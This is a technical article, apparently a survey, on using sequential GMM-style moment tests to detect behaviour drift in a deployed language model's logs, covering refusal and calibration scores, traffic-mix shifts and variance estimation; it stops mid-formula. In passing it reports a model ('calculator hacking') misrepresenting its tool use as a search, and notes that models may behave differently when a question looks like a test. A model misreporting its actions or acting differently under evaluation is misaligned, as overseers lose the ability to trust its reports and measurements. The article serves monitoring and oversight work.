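# Sequential moment-condition tests for detecting behaviour drift in a deployed model's logs

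## Background: logs, moment conditions and repeated testing

Sequential moment-condition tests check repeatedly, as data arrive, whether certain averages still have the values they had at an earlier date. Econometricians developed them to detect shifts in the relationships in economic data. The same mathematics applies to a deployed language model, because its operator keeps a log of interactions and can turn each one into a number, such as 1 if the model refused a request and 0 if it answered. Suppose the model refused 4% of requests before release and 5% this week. The model may have changed, the users may have changed, or the difference may be chance. A useful monitor has to distinguish these explanations with a known error rate.

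### What a log records

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, represents the interaction at time t as a triple: the prompt with its context, the model's response, and any reaction that follows from the user, a software tool or the environment. The reaction might be a thumbs-down, a rephrased question, or an error message from a program the model wrote. A score is a number computed from this record. Scores that depend only on the response can be computed immediately, but a score for whether the answer worked also requires the reaction, which may come days later or never.

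Real logs often hold less than the full triple. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, published a year of records from a commercial platform, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. Each record identifies the user, the model and the serving machine, and gives start and finish times and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The records contain no text, so they can be used to compute an average response length but not a refusal rate. An operator who wants to monitor refusals must therefore score the text before discarding it, commonly by having a second model judge the answers. Because the measured refusal rate then also depends on the judge, an update to the judge can look like a change in the monitored model.

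### Behaviour drift and changes in the inputs

Behaviour drift is a change in a model's responses to comparable inputs. The obvious cause is new weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), which providers install under unchanged product names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Behaviour can also drift without new weights. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists prompt changes, retrieval of outside documents, safety patches and new tools among the possible causes. An operator may edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or save money by moving to serving software that stores the weights at lower precision. For a monitor, these are all the same kind of event, because the log shows only how the whole deployed system responds.

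A little notation separates drift from a change in the inputs. Let Y be the refusal score, let π(x) be the share of requests of type x at time t, and let r(x) be the chance that the system refuses a request of that type. Then

$$E[Y_t] = \sum_x \pi_t(x)\, r_t(x).$$

Drift is a change in r, but a change in π alone also moves the average. Suppose a model refuses 2% of the requests from a software company and 10% of those from a public chatbot. If the company sends three quarters of the traffic, the overall refusal rate is 4%. If its share falls to half, the rate rises to 6%, even though the model has not changed.

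Shifts like this are routine. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied billions of requests on Alibaba's cloud and found that, for one model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the traffic. Each of the largest clients sent fairly similar requests over time, but at varying rates, so the overall mix changed. In one workload, the highest average response length in a day was 1.46 times the lowest. Shifts can be larger over longer periods. Nixon and colleagues report that median output length fell from a few hundred tokens to under one hundred over the year they studied. During the same months, the most popular models changed and new users arrived with longer prompts, so the fall is not evidence that any particular model became terser.

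Some writers use "drift" for all of this. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures in AI systems, has a single class of "model drift" that covers silent updates by a provider, shifts in the inputs, and the loss of quality as prompts grow longer. This class is too coarse for testing, though it makes sense to an operator who sees outputs change without having touched anything. Only the silent update is a change in r, and rolling back the model does not fix a problem caused by a change in its users.

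The cleanest way to separate the two is to hold the inputs fixed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, measures drift between consecutive versions as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where g(x) is the type of outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human. One estimates D by running both versions on a stored set of requests. The statistic misses any change in what an answer contains so long as the outcome type stays the same, as *RADE* acknowledges. It also has a noise floor, since most models pick their words partly at random: Kaplan cites earlier measurements in which the same version of a model disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

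A live log almost never contains the same request answered by two versions of the model, so a log monitor has to make the inputs comparable in some other way, such as following one stable class of requests. The advantage of a log is that it records real use. Any stored set of probes can fail if the model behaves differently when a question looks like a test, and Kaplan concedes that behavioural measurement in general has this weakness.

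### Moment conditions and the idea of GMM

Suppose testers found before release that the model refuses 4% of a certain class of requests. The claim that nothing has changed is then

$$E[Y_t - 0.04] = 0.$$

This is a moment condition, a statement that some function of the data averages to zero in the population. Here the population is everything the unchanged system would produce, and the log is a sample from it. In any batch of a thousand records, the average will miss zero by a little, and a test checks whether it misses by more than chance allows.

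The number 0.04 was measured outside the log. Without that measurement, the reference rate would be an unknown parameter θ, and the condition would be E[Y − θ] = 0. Statisticians call this case exactly identified because it has as many parameters (p = 1) as conditions (q = 1). Setting θ to the observed refusal rate makes the sample average of Y − θ exactly zero whatever that rate is, so the fitted condition would still hold if refusals tripled. An exactly identified set of conditions therefore can't be tested, and re-estimating the reference value from the records under test leaves nothing to test.

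More conditions than parameters give the data a chance to disagree. Suppose the unknown refusal rate should be the same on weekdays and at weekends. That makes two conditions,

$$E[(Y_t-\theta)\,W_t]=0, \qquad E[(Y_t-\theta)(1-W_t)]=0,$$

where W is 1 on weekdays and 0 otherwise. With q = 2 and p = 1 the model is over-identified, and q − p = 1 restriction is open to testing. Say the log shows 190 refusals in 5,000 weekday records (3.8%) and 88 in 2,000 weekend records (4.4%). No single θ satisfies both conditions in the sample.

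The generalized method of moments, or GMM, settles on the value that comes closest. Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, set out the general theory. Stack the q sample averages into a vector $\bar g(\theta)$, choose a q-by-q weighting matrix A, and take

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \bar g(\theta)'\,A\,\bar g(\theta).$$

The matrix sets how much each condition counts, and the efficient choice gives less weight to noisier averages. In the example, if the records are independent and equally variable, the fitted value under that choice is the pooled rate of 278 in 7,000, or 3.97%. The weekday rate is 0.17 percentage points below the fitted value, and the weekend rate is 0.43 points above it. A test of the restriction uses these differences.

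GMM is useful for logs because it requires few assumptions about the data. A later survey, *Generalized Method of Moments Estimation* (Hansen, 2007), stresses that GMM does not require a full account of how the data arise. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of all conversations with a chatbot, but it is feasible to make a claim about a few averages.

Hansen assumed in 1982 that the series is stationary and ergodic. A series is stationary if the statistical behaviour of a stretch of records does not depend on its date, and ergodic, roughly, if averages over a long enough stretch approach the population values. A weekly rhythm and a growing customer base can make a log non-stationary even if the model never changes.

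### Serial dependence and the long-run variance

Hansen's theory does not require records to be independent. This matters for logs because records close together in time tend to be correlated, which is called serial dependence.

Conversations are one source of clumps of related requests in a log. In a 12-hour window of traffic to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Xiang and colleagues identified about 57,000 conversations of more than one turn, with an average length of 3.5 turns. If the model refuses the first question in a conversation, it will probably refuse the follow-up too. Software that calls a model automatically makes the clumps bigger. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes sessions in which context accumulates over many steps and tool results keep triggering further calls to the model. In the platform data of Nixon and colleagues, roughly half of all repeat requests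 from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, and about 80% within ten seconds.

Unrelated users can also produce correlated records. Traffic on that platform peaked in the afternoon and evening, UTC, and on weekdays, so the users who dominate at 3 p.m. differ from those who dominate at 3 a.m. For one popular model, many users became active within the same few days, possibly through related accounts or a shared application. A news story, or a trick shared on social media for getting round refusals, would also make scores correlated.

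Dependence matters because it changes how much an average fluctuates. Write g for the quantity in the moment condition, here Y − 0.04, and let γ(j) be the covariance between its values j records apart, the autocovariance at lag j. The long-run variance is the sum over all lags,

$$\Omega = \sum_{j=-\infty}^{\infty}\gamma_j = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j,$$

and for large n the variance of the sample average is close to Ω/n. With independent records every term except γ(0) vanishes and Ω is the ordinary variance. With several moment conditions Ω is a matrix.

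In an extreme case, every conversation has four turns, stored one after another, and the model refuses either all four or none. Two neighbouring records belong to the same conversation three quarters of the time, so γ(1) is three quarters of γ(0). Similarly, γ(2) is half of γ(0), γ(3) is a quarter, and the later autocovariances are zero. The sum is γ(0) × (1 + 2 × 1.5), four times the ordinary variance, so 10,000 such records carry as much information as 2,500 independent ones. With those 10,000 records and a 4% refusal rate, an analyst who ignored the dependence would calculate a standard error of 0.20 percentage points instead of 0.39, and a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 33% of the time.

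In practice Ω is unknown. In *HAR Inference*, a guide to testing with correlated data, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018) say the basic difficulty is that the formula for Ω has infinitely many autocovariances, which the analyst must estimate from a finite sample.

### Why a test that is valid once fails when repeated

Assume now that Ω is known exactly. An ordinary 5% test divides the sample average by its standard error and rejects if the result lies beyond ±1.96. When nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Monitoring repeats the test, which makes a false alarm more likely. If an operator tests a new, independent batch of records each day for 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

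Many dashboards instead show and test the running average of all the data so far. Successive tests share most of their data, so the overall error rate rises more slowly. Medical statisticians met this problem early, in clinical trials where doctors wanted to see results before the end. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recall McPherson's calculation that testing accumulating data ten times without adjustment raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20% (ten independent batches would raise it to 40%).

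Slower growth does not mean that the error levels off. Let Z(n) be the standardized sum of the first n scores when the moment condition holds. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem of probability, states that with probability one

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{|Z_n|}{\sqrt{2\log\log n}} = 1.$$

The denominator grows without limit, so |Z(n)| eventually exceeds any fixed cut-off, including 1.96. But the denominator grows very slowly, passing 1.96 at around 900 records and reaching 3 only at about 10³⁹. A stricter fixed cut-off therefore delays the crossing considerably, although an unlucky run may still cross it early.

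Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that an econometrician who reruns a one-shot test for a break each time new data arrive will, with probability one, eventually report a break that never happened. They proposed a monitoring rule designed for repeated use. The same problem arose in online experiments two decades later, when companies gave their staff live dashboards comparing two versions of a web page. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that stopping at the first significant result can more than double the error rate by 10,000 observations, which is an ordinary size for such an experiment but small for a busy model's log.

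A monitor therefore needs a guarantee about its whole run, which can be one of two kinds. Let T be the number of records before a false alarm if nothing changes. The first kind limits the probability that T falls within the planned run to a chosen level, such as 5%. The second kind sets a minimum for the average of T, which engineers call the average run length. *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection* (2019) describes the standard construction for the second kind. If each look has the same chance α of a false alarm, given that none has occurred so far, the average wait is 1/α looks.

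A bound on the probability of a false alarm is a much stronger guarantee than a bound on the average wait for one, though the two are easy to confuse. With hourly looks at α = 0.001, false alarms come on average every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but the chance of getting through a year of 8,760 looks without one is about 0.02%. The stronger guarantee does imply the weaker one, since a monitor with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in N records has an average wait of at least 0.95N records. But it also slows detection of real changes, because keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% over the whole run requires more evidence at each look. One false alarm every six weeks is acceptable if an alarm sends an engineer to read fifty transcripts, but if it takes the model out of service, the operator will want the bound on the probability.

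## Choosing moment conditions from the logs

### From an interaction to a score

In Xie's notation, the record of prompt, response and feedback at time t is X = (P, R, U), and a score is a function of that record and the past:

$$S_t = \phi_t(X_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ stands for everything in the log up to the previous interaction. The score may depend on the past because some behaviours only show up against it. An answer may contradict one that the same user received an hour earlier, or the user may be asking the same question for the third time.

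Xie treats the response as a random draw from a distribution Q, which depends on the prompt, the past and the whole deployed system. Behaviour drift is a change in Q. The refusal chance r(x) is the average refusal score under Q for requests of type x. A score captures very little of Q, so two versions of a model can give quite different answers and still have the same average score. Xie proposes no universal score, but mentions calibration errors, human corrections and error rates within a user subgroup among the candidates.

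The subscript on φ allows the scoring rule to change over time, but a drift monitor needs a fixed rule, because revising the rule can cause an alarm by itself. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how researchers at OpenAI keep the rule fixed for ChatGPT. They write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, forecast the rate of that misbehaviour before a model's release, and grade real traffic with the same prompt afterwards.

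A fixed rule also needs a fixed waiting time for feedback. Suppose the score is 1 when a user complains. Users have had days to complain about last week's outputs but only hours to complain about this morning's, so the model will seem to have improved. Counting only complaints that arrive within 24 hours, and leaving out records less than 24 hours old, removes the problem.

### What the common scores can reveal

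Refusals are hard to count accurately. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this method with three human annotators on XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, and a trained classifier called WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. Responses that partly complied were the hard ones to classify.

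Phrase matching also depends on the model's wording. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends the method as close to human judgement on XSTest. But for a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), it reports a refusal rate of 0.4% from phrase matching and 3.2% from a safety classifier, because such models do not reliably refuse in standard words. *Refusal Steering* (2025) shows Chinese models avoiding politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the official account. If an update teaches a model to deflect instead of apologizing, the refusal rate measured by phrase matching will fall.

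Format validity and response length require no judgement. A program can check whether an answer parses as JSON, a standard format for structured data, and a failure often points to a broken template or a truncated output. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, warns that a system can keep returning technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety declines.

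A change in response length is easy to detect but hard to interpret, as a case in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows. On April 16, 2026, the company added an instruction to its coding tool's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression on the evaluations staff ran. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. A length score would almost certainly have moved at once, since the instruction was meant to shorten answers, but it would have moved just as much if quality had not suffered.

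Tool-call failures are errors returned when the model calls a search engine, a database or another program. They reveal invalid arguments and changed interfaces. Naveed and colleagues note that an agent can also loop, make unnecessary calls, or reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, and these problems do not necessarily produce an error. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. If such a call succeeds, the failure count does not rise.

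Automatic task checks, such as running a test suite on generated code, come closest to measuring what an operator wants to know. But they exist only for some tasks, and the success rate also falls when users bring harder problems, even if the model hasn't changed.

A judging model can score nearly anything that someone can describe in a grading prompt. Williams and colleagues use one to track 20 categories of misbehaviour, including deception about tool use. Judging is also cheap. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals, puts the cost of labelling refusals at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. But judges can disagree. The two judges in Kireyev's study gave the same label to 89% of the responses that both rated.

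Practitioners seem to monitor what is easy to measure. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, the most common monitoring targets include speed and cost, shifts in the inputs, safety, and shifts in the outputs. Only two sources include concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes, as a target. Monitoring it usually requires knowing the correct outcomes. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, nine evaluate it in live production.

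### Unconditional and conditional moments

The condition E[S − μ] = 0 says that the average score S equals a fixed value μ. It is unconditional, so it averages over whatever prompts arrive, and a shift in the mix of prompts can make it fail.

Kireyev's data contain a large shift of this kind. One dataset holds 36,410 conversations between users of a free chatbot and a single fixed version of GPT-4-Turbo, all starting with a prompt that a moderation filter rated as at least slightly risky. The refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev fitted a statistical model to predict refusals from the moderation score and from 1,024 numbers encoding the content of the prompt. He scored how well it ranked conversations by refusal risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the date changed the score by less than 0.001. The date should have improved the score if the same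 prompts had become more likely to be refused, so the rise seems to come from different prompts. An alarm on the plain refusal rate would probably have been a false alarm about the model.

The word "probably" is needed because some kinds of prompt may have first appeared in March. If so, the November records don't show how the deployed model would have treated them earlier, and a flexible statistical model can fit their refusals as an effect of content whether or not the deployed model's behaviour changed.

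To isolate the effect of the traffic mix, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic and from its own, then compared how often it misbehaved in each category. The largest difference between the two sources was about 2.5-fold.

A conditional moment condition takes the mix out of the comparison. Let r₀(x) be the expected score for prompt x before any drift. The claim that nothing has changed becomes

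$$E[S_t - r_0(P_t)\mid P_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = 0.$$

The error S − r₀ must now average zero for every kind of prompt, and not just overall. Nobody can check every kind, but the claim has a consequence that is easy to test. If the error averages zero given the prompt, so does its product with any feature z of the prompt:

$$E[z(P_t)\,(S_t - r_0(P_t))] = 0.$$

Each feature supplies one moment condition. In the earlier example, the model refuses 2% of the software company's requests and 10% of the public chatbot's. Subtracting 0.02 from the company's scores and 0.10 from the chatbot's gives an average error of zero at any mix of the two. If an update raises the company's rate to 4% and lowers the chatbot's to 8%, with equal traffic from each, the average error is still zero. But when the error is multiplied by an indicator that is 1 for the company and 0 for the chatbot, the product averages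 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so a test with this feature can detect the update.

Giacomini and White (2003) did the same for economic forecasts in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. Earlier tests checked whether two forecasting models were equally accurate on average. Theirs check whether today's information can predict which of two methods will be more accurate next time. Two methods can pass the older test and fail the newer one if each is more accurate in different, recognizable circumstances. The newer tests also allow the distribution of the data to change over time, which suits a log better than assuming stationarity.

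To use conditional moments, the operator needs an estimate of r₀ for each kind of prompt, which is simple for six categories but difficult for free text. Each feature must also be fixed before the outcome that the score measures. Response length therefore can't be used as a feature for a refusal score, because refusals tend to be short and the error would be correlated with length even if the model never changed.

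### Two worked examples

**Example A** is an hourly refusal rate. The operator picks a class of requests, computes the share Y that the model refuses in each hour, and compares it with the mean μ of a baseline sample, a set of m hours that the operator assumes to be free of drift. The moment condition is

$$E[Y_t - \mu] = 0,$$

with one condition and one unknown mean, so q = p = 1. Because the condition is exactly identified, a test has to estimate μ from the baseline hours and apply it to later ones.

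Each hour counts equally, regardless of how many requests it had. At a 4% refusal rate with independent requests, the standard error of the hourly share is 2.8 percentage points in an hour with 50 requests and 0.28 in an hour with 5,000. The moment condition is also unconditional, so an alarm could reflect either drift or a change in the users.

**Example B** is about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success. For each task the model states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and an automatic check sets y to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The conditions are

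$$E[z_t\,(y_t - \theta c_t)] = 0, \qquad z_t = (1,\; c_t,\; L_t,\; H_t)',$$

where L is 1 for prompts in one particular language, say Swahili, and H is 1 for long prompts. With q = 4 and p = 1, there are three restrictions to test. The parameter θ is the ratio of success to stated confidence, so at θ = 0.9 the model succeeds nine tenths as often as it claims. The constant applies this ratio to all tasks together, L and H require it to hold for Swahili and for long prompts too, and c checks that it does not depend on how confident the model is. Although c is an output of the model, it can serve as a feature because the model states it before the check decides y.

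Suppose the model's average confidence is 0.80 in both English and Swahili, and it succeeds on 72% of tasks in each, so θ = 0.9. If an update lowers both success rates to 64%, the conditions hold again at θ = 0.8. To detect this uniform shift in calibration, one has to compare θ before and after the update.

If success falls to 48% in Swahili alone, no single value of θ restores the fit, because English requires θ = 0.9 and Swahili requires θ = 0.6. If Swahili makes up a fifth of the tasks, the moment condition for the constant gives θ = 0.84. At that value, the observed success rate is 4.8 points above the predicted rate in English and 19.2 points below it in Swahili.

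Ordinary updates can cause a failure like this. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which further training made models overconfident in low-resource languages (those with little text to learn from). The further training included no text in these languages, and performance in them did not improve.

A single θ may not fit even the first day's logs. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. If the restrictions fail in the baseline sample, a test of them will reject even without drift. The operator can give Mandarin its own parameter, which uses up one restriction, or test whether the moments have changed rather than whether they are zero.

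The measured gap between confidence and accuracy can also depend on the source of c. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with the probability that models assign internally to their chosen answer. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, the average gap was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for the internal probability, while in English the two gaps were about equal. Answers with a stated confidence also failed to parse more often. An operator who drops unparseable records is monitoring a selected sample, and an update that changes the parsing rate changes the selection.

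Economists have long tested forecasts using conditions of the same form as Example B. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, asked what preferences would make a series of forecasts rational. For example, a forecaster who minds overestimates more than underestimates will sensibly aim low. Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, study a version in which one unknown parameter measures this asymmetry and d features of the forecaster's information supply d conditions, leaving d − 1 restrictions to test. The asymmetry parameter absorbs a constant bias in the forecasts, as θ absorbs uniform overconfidence. A bias that varies with information the forecaster already had is evidence against rationality.

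### How many moments to use

A test cannot detect a change if all its moment conditions still hold. Suppose that in Example B the success rate on legal questions halves from 72% to 36%, and these questions make up 5% of tasks in each language, at each prompt length and at each level of confidence. Overall success falls to 70.2% and θ to about 0.88, but the three restrictions still hold. The test would detect the drop if the operator had included an indicator for legal questions.

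Faults can arise in places that nobody would list in advance. Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes. One was a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and at first the company had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. An indicator for resumed sessions would have concentrated the bug's effect in one moment condition.

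Including every feature in the log reduces the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change. The J test, the standard test of over-identifying restrictions, combines the deviations of all q fitted moments from their expected values into one statistic. It compares that statistic with a chi-square distribution with q − p degrees of freedom, where p is the number of estimated parameters. Moments that the change does not affect add noise to the statistic and raise the cut-off. In large samples, if a 5% test of 3 restrictions detects a change 80% of the time, adding unaffected moments lowers that rate to 36% with 30 restrictions and 19% with 100.

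In smaller samples, the test can lose all its power. The evidence for this comes from panel-data econometrics, which studies many individuals over a few periods, not from model logs. In *On Testing Overidentifying Restrictions in Dynamic Panel Data Models*, Bowsher (2000) simulated data in which each individual's outcome depends on their previous outcome. Earlier outcomes serve as the features, so T periods give (T − 1)(T − 2)/2 conditions, or 91 for T = 15, with one parameter to estimate. The conditions hold if the random shocks are uncorrelated over time. Bowsher ran the J test at the 10% level on 5,000 simulated panels with uncorrelated shocks and 5,000 with correlated ones, then repeated this with fewer conditions by dropping the older outcomes.

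| Conditions used | False rejections, 100 individuals | Correct rejections, 100 individuals | False rejections, 200 individuals | Correct rejections, 200 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 38.8% |
| 63 | 2.4% | 23.4% | 9.6% | 55.5% |
| 46 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 25 | 8.5% | 90.5% | 10.3% | 79.2% |
| 13 | 7.3% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

With 100 individuals and all 91 conditions, the test never rejected. This is partly because the J statistic cannot exceed 100 when the same 100 individuals are used for both the moments and the estimate of their variance, but the 10% cut-off for 90 restrictions is about 107.6. (The bound is exact if the variance estimate uses the final parameter value without centring the moments, and approximate if it uses a preliminary value.) Adjusting the cut-off to give a true 10% rate of false rejections raised the power to only 21.7%,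 compared with 92.1% with 25 conditions. With 200 individuals and a weaker correlation to detect, the false-rejection rate was correct throughout, but 25 conditions still gave twice the power of 91.

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. With 13 conditions, one for each usable period, the test could only check whether the parameter was the same in every period. Correlated shocks biased the estimate equally in all periods, so the same wrong value fitted every one and the test rejected no more often than it would by chance. The legal questions in Example B go undetected for the same reason.

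A busy log has far more than 200 records, so an operator using four moments need not worry about Bowsher's extreme case. *Constructive Instrumental Variable Identification and Inference with Many Weak Interaction Moments* (2025) proves, for a related estimator, that the test keeps its chi-square distribution if the cube of the number of moments becomes negligible relative to the sample size. This condition on growth sets no exact limit, but the cube is 64 for four moments and about 750,000 for 91. The usable sample can be much smaller than the log, because a monitor that tests each day separately has only one day's records and only some tasks have automatic checks. Correlated records also carry less information than independent ones.

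It is safest to base the moments on a list of the failures that would make the operator act. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly recommends using a "production contract" when accepting updates from a model provider. The contract defines unacceptable failures for each application, with metrics and thresholds for each category of risk. Writing the list before looking at live data also prevents the analyst from picking whichever feature happens to look alarming.

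Automatic selection can help, but it should use only baseline records and then stay fixed. Lee and Wang note that six candidate features already allow 63 subsets, and in their simulations a procedure that dropped uninformative conditions increased the power of the test. But the procedure also drops conditions that conflict with the rest, so on live records it could remove the Swahili condition just when that condition starts to fail.

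When a fault is likely to affect only one moment, separate tests detect it more reliably than a joint test. In the large-sample calculation above, 100 independent tests at the 0.05% level would have a 43% chance of detecting a change confined to one moment, compared with 19% for the joint test. The joint test does better when a change consists of small shifts in many moments.

Bowsher also suggests checking whether a test has any power by adding a condition known to be false and seeing whether the test rejects. An operator can do much the same by changing a tenth of the Swahili successes to failures in a copy of the baseline log and running the test on it.

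## Estimating the variance when records are correlated

### How correlation widens the standard error

In Example A, suppose the hourly refusal share has a standard deviation of 0.023 and neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that the correlation halves with each further hour, as it does in a first-order autoregression, where each deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. Then

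$$\Omega = \gamma_0\,\bigl(1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots)\bigr) = \gamma_0\,\frac{1+0.5}{1-0.5} = 3\gamma_0.$$

The long-run standard deviation is therefore 0.04 instead of 0.023, and the standard error of a 30-day average (720 hours) is 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.09. A nominal 5% test that ignores the correlation rejects about 26% of the time when nothing has drifted. If the correlation between hours is 0.8, Ω is nine times γ₀ and the test rejects about 51% of the time.

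The earlier example of four-turn conversations is an extreme case of a general rule. If every session has n turns and any two scores in a session have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the scores were independent. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. For ten turns and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9(0.3) = 3.7. The factor is larger when sessions vary in length, because long sessions supply more of the records. If half the sessions have one turn and half have 19, the mean length is still 10 but the factor is 6.1.

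How much correlation raises the variance depends heavily on the product. Multi-turn requests made up almost 10% of the DeepSeek-R1 workload that Xiang and colleagues studied. With 3.5 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 within each conversation, the variance for that workload would be only about 8% higher than if requests were independent. For a coding agent that makes 30 calls per session, the same correlation would make the variance 9.7 times as large.

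### Weighted autocovariances and batch means

Ω is a sum of autocovariances, but adding up all the sample autocovariances does not estimate it. Deviations from a sample mean sum to zero, so the full sum is exactly zero in every sample. The usual solution, the Newey–West estimator, gives less weight to longer lags and stops at a bandwidth ℓ:

$$\hat\Omega = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{\ell}\right)\hat\gamma_k, \qquad \hat\gamma_k = \frac1n\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(Y_t-\bar Y)(Y_{t-k}-\bar Y).$$

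In Example B each autocovariance is a 4-by-4 matrix, and Ω has ten distinct entries to estimate.

A short bandwidth leaves out real correlation. In Example A, a bandwidth of 3 hours gives an average estimate of about 1.8γ₀ instead of 3γ₀, and the 5% test still rejects about 13% of the time. A longer bandwidth reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier. *Estimation of the long-run variance of nonlinear time series* (2024) proves that the bias shrinks at a rate set by how fast the autocovariances decay, so no single bandwidth suits every log.

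The traditional rule for choosing the bandwidth, which Lazarus, Lewis and Stock trace to work by Andrews and by Newey and West, minimizes the mean squared error of the variance estimate. For Example A with 720 hours, it gives a bandwidth of about 12 hours. Lazarus and colleagues instead recommend 1.3√n, which is 35 hours here, with "fixed-b" critical values of about ±2.1 rather than ±1.96 to allow for the extra noise. The longer bandwidth gives a worse estimate of Ω but a better test, because a wider cut-off can allow for noise more easily than for an unknown bias.

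For a single restriction, they prefer to estimate Ω from slow cosine waves:

$$\hat\Omega = \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Lambda_j^2, \qquad \Lambda_j = \sqrt{\frac2n}\,\sum_{t=1}^{n} Y_t\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi j\,(t-\tfrac12)}{n}\right).$$

They set the number of waves to B = 0.4n^(2/3), which gives 32 for n = 720 hours, and take the critical values from an ordinary t distribution with B degrees of freedom.

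The batch-means method is simpler. The analyst cuts the baseline into consecutive batches of ℓ hours, averages each one, and multiplies the variance of those averages by ℓ. Daily batches in a 30-day baseline give 30 averages. The estimate of Ω then has a standard error of about 26%, so the test should use a t distribution with 29 degrees of freedom. If the batches are too short, their averages remain correlated and the estimate is too low, while very long batches leave too few averages. Leung and Chan (2022), in *On Nonparametric Estimation in Online Problems*, note that with overlapping batches the method is equivalent to Newey–West in large samples.

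All these methods treat records as related when they are close together in the series, which is a mistake for a raw log. Suppose a service handles 5,000 requests an hour and users take two minutes to reply. About 170 records from other people separate one turn of a conversation from the next, so a bandwidth of 35 records would miss the correlation within conversations. Hourly averages avoid the problem for all but the longest sessions.

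### Grouping records by session or user

Another remedy is to treat the session as the unit of data. With N records in total, the variance of the average is approximately

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(Y_i-\bar Y)\Bigr)^2,$$

where c runs over the sessions. The formula allows any pattern of correlation inside a session and has no bandwidth. One can also resample whole sessions at random and see how much the average varies. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this for test questions that a model answers several times.

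This method requires choosing how to group the records. Grouping by session misses the correlation between sessions when the same user returns every day with the same kind of request, and grouping by user misses the correlation between users when a news story affects everyone. Grouping by customer account catches more of the correlation but can leave very few groups. In Xiang and colleagues' data, 29 clients sent 90% of the traffic, which is equivalent to having at most 36 equally large clients. With so few groups, the formula becomes unreliable and usually gives a standard error that is too small, and one large client can dominate the result.

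### Updating the estimate without storing the log

Newey–West is awkward for a continuous stream because the bandwidth should grow with the sample. Each time it grows, the weights on all earlier pairs of records change, and the computer has to go back over the stored scores. A simple alternative, used in *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), is to divide the stream into increasingly long blocks and keep only a few running totals.

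Leung and Chan found a more accurate method. They estimate Ω by

$$\hat\Omega_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{|i-j|}{t_n}\right)\mathbf 1\{|i-j|\le s_{\max(i,j)}\}\,(Y_i-\bar Y_n)(Y_j-\bar Y_n).$$

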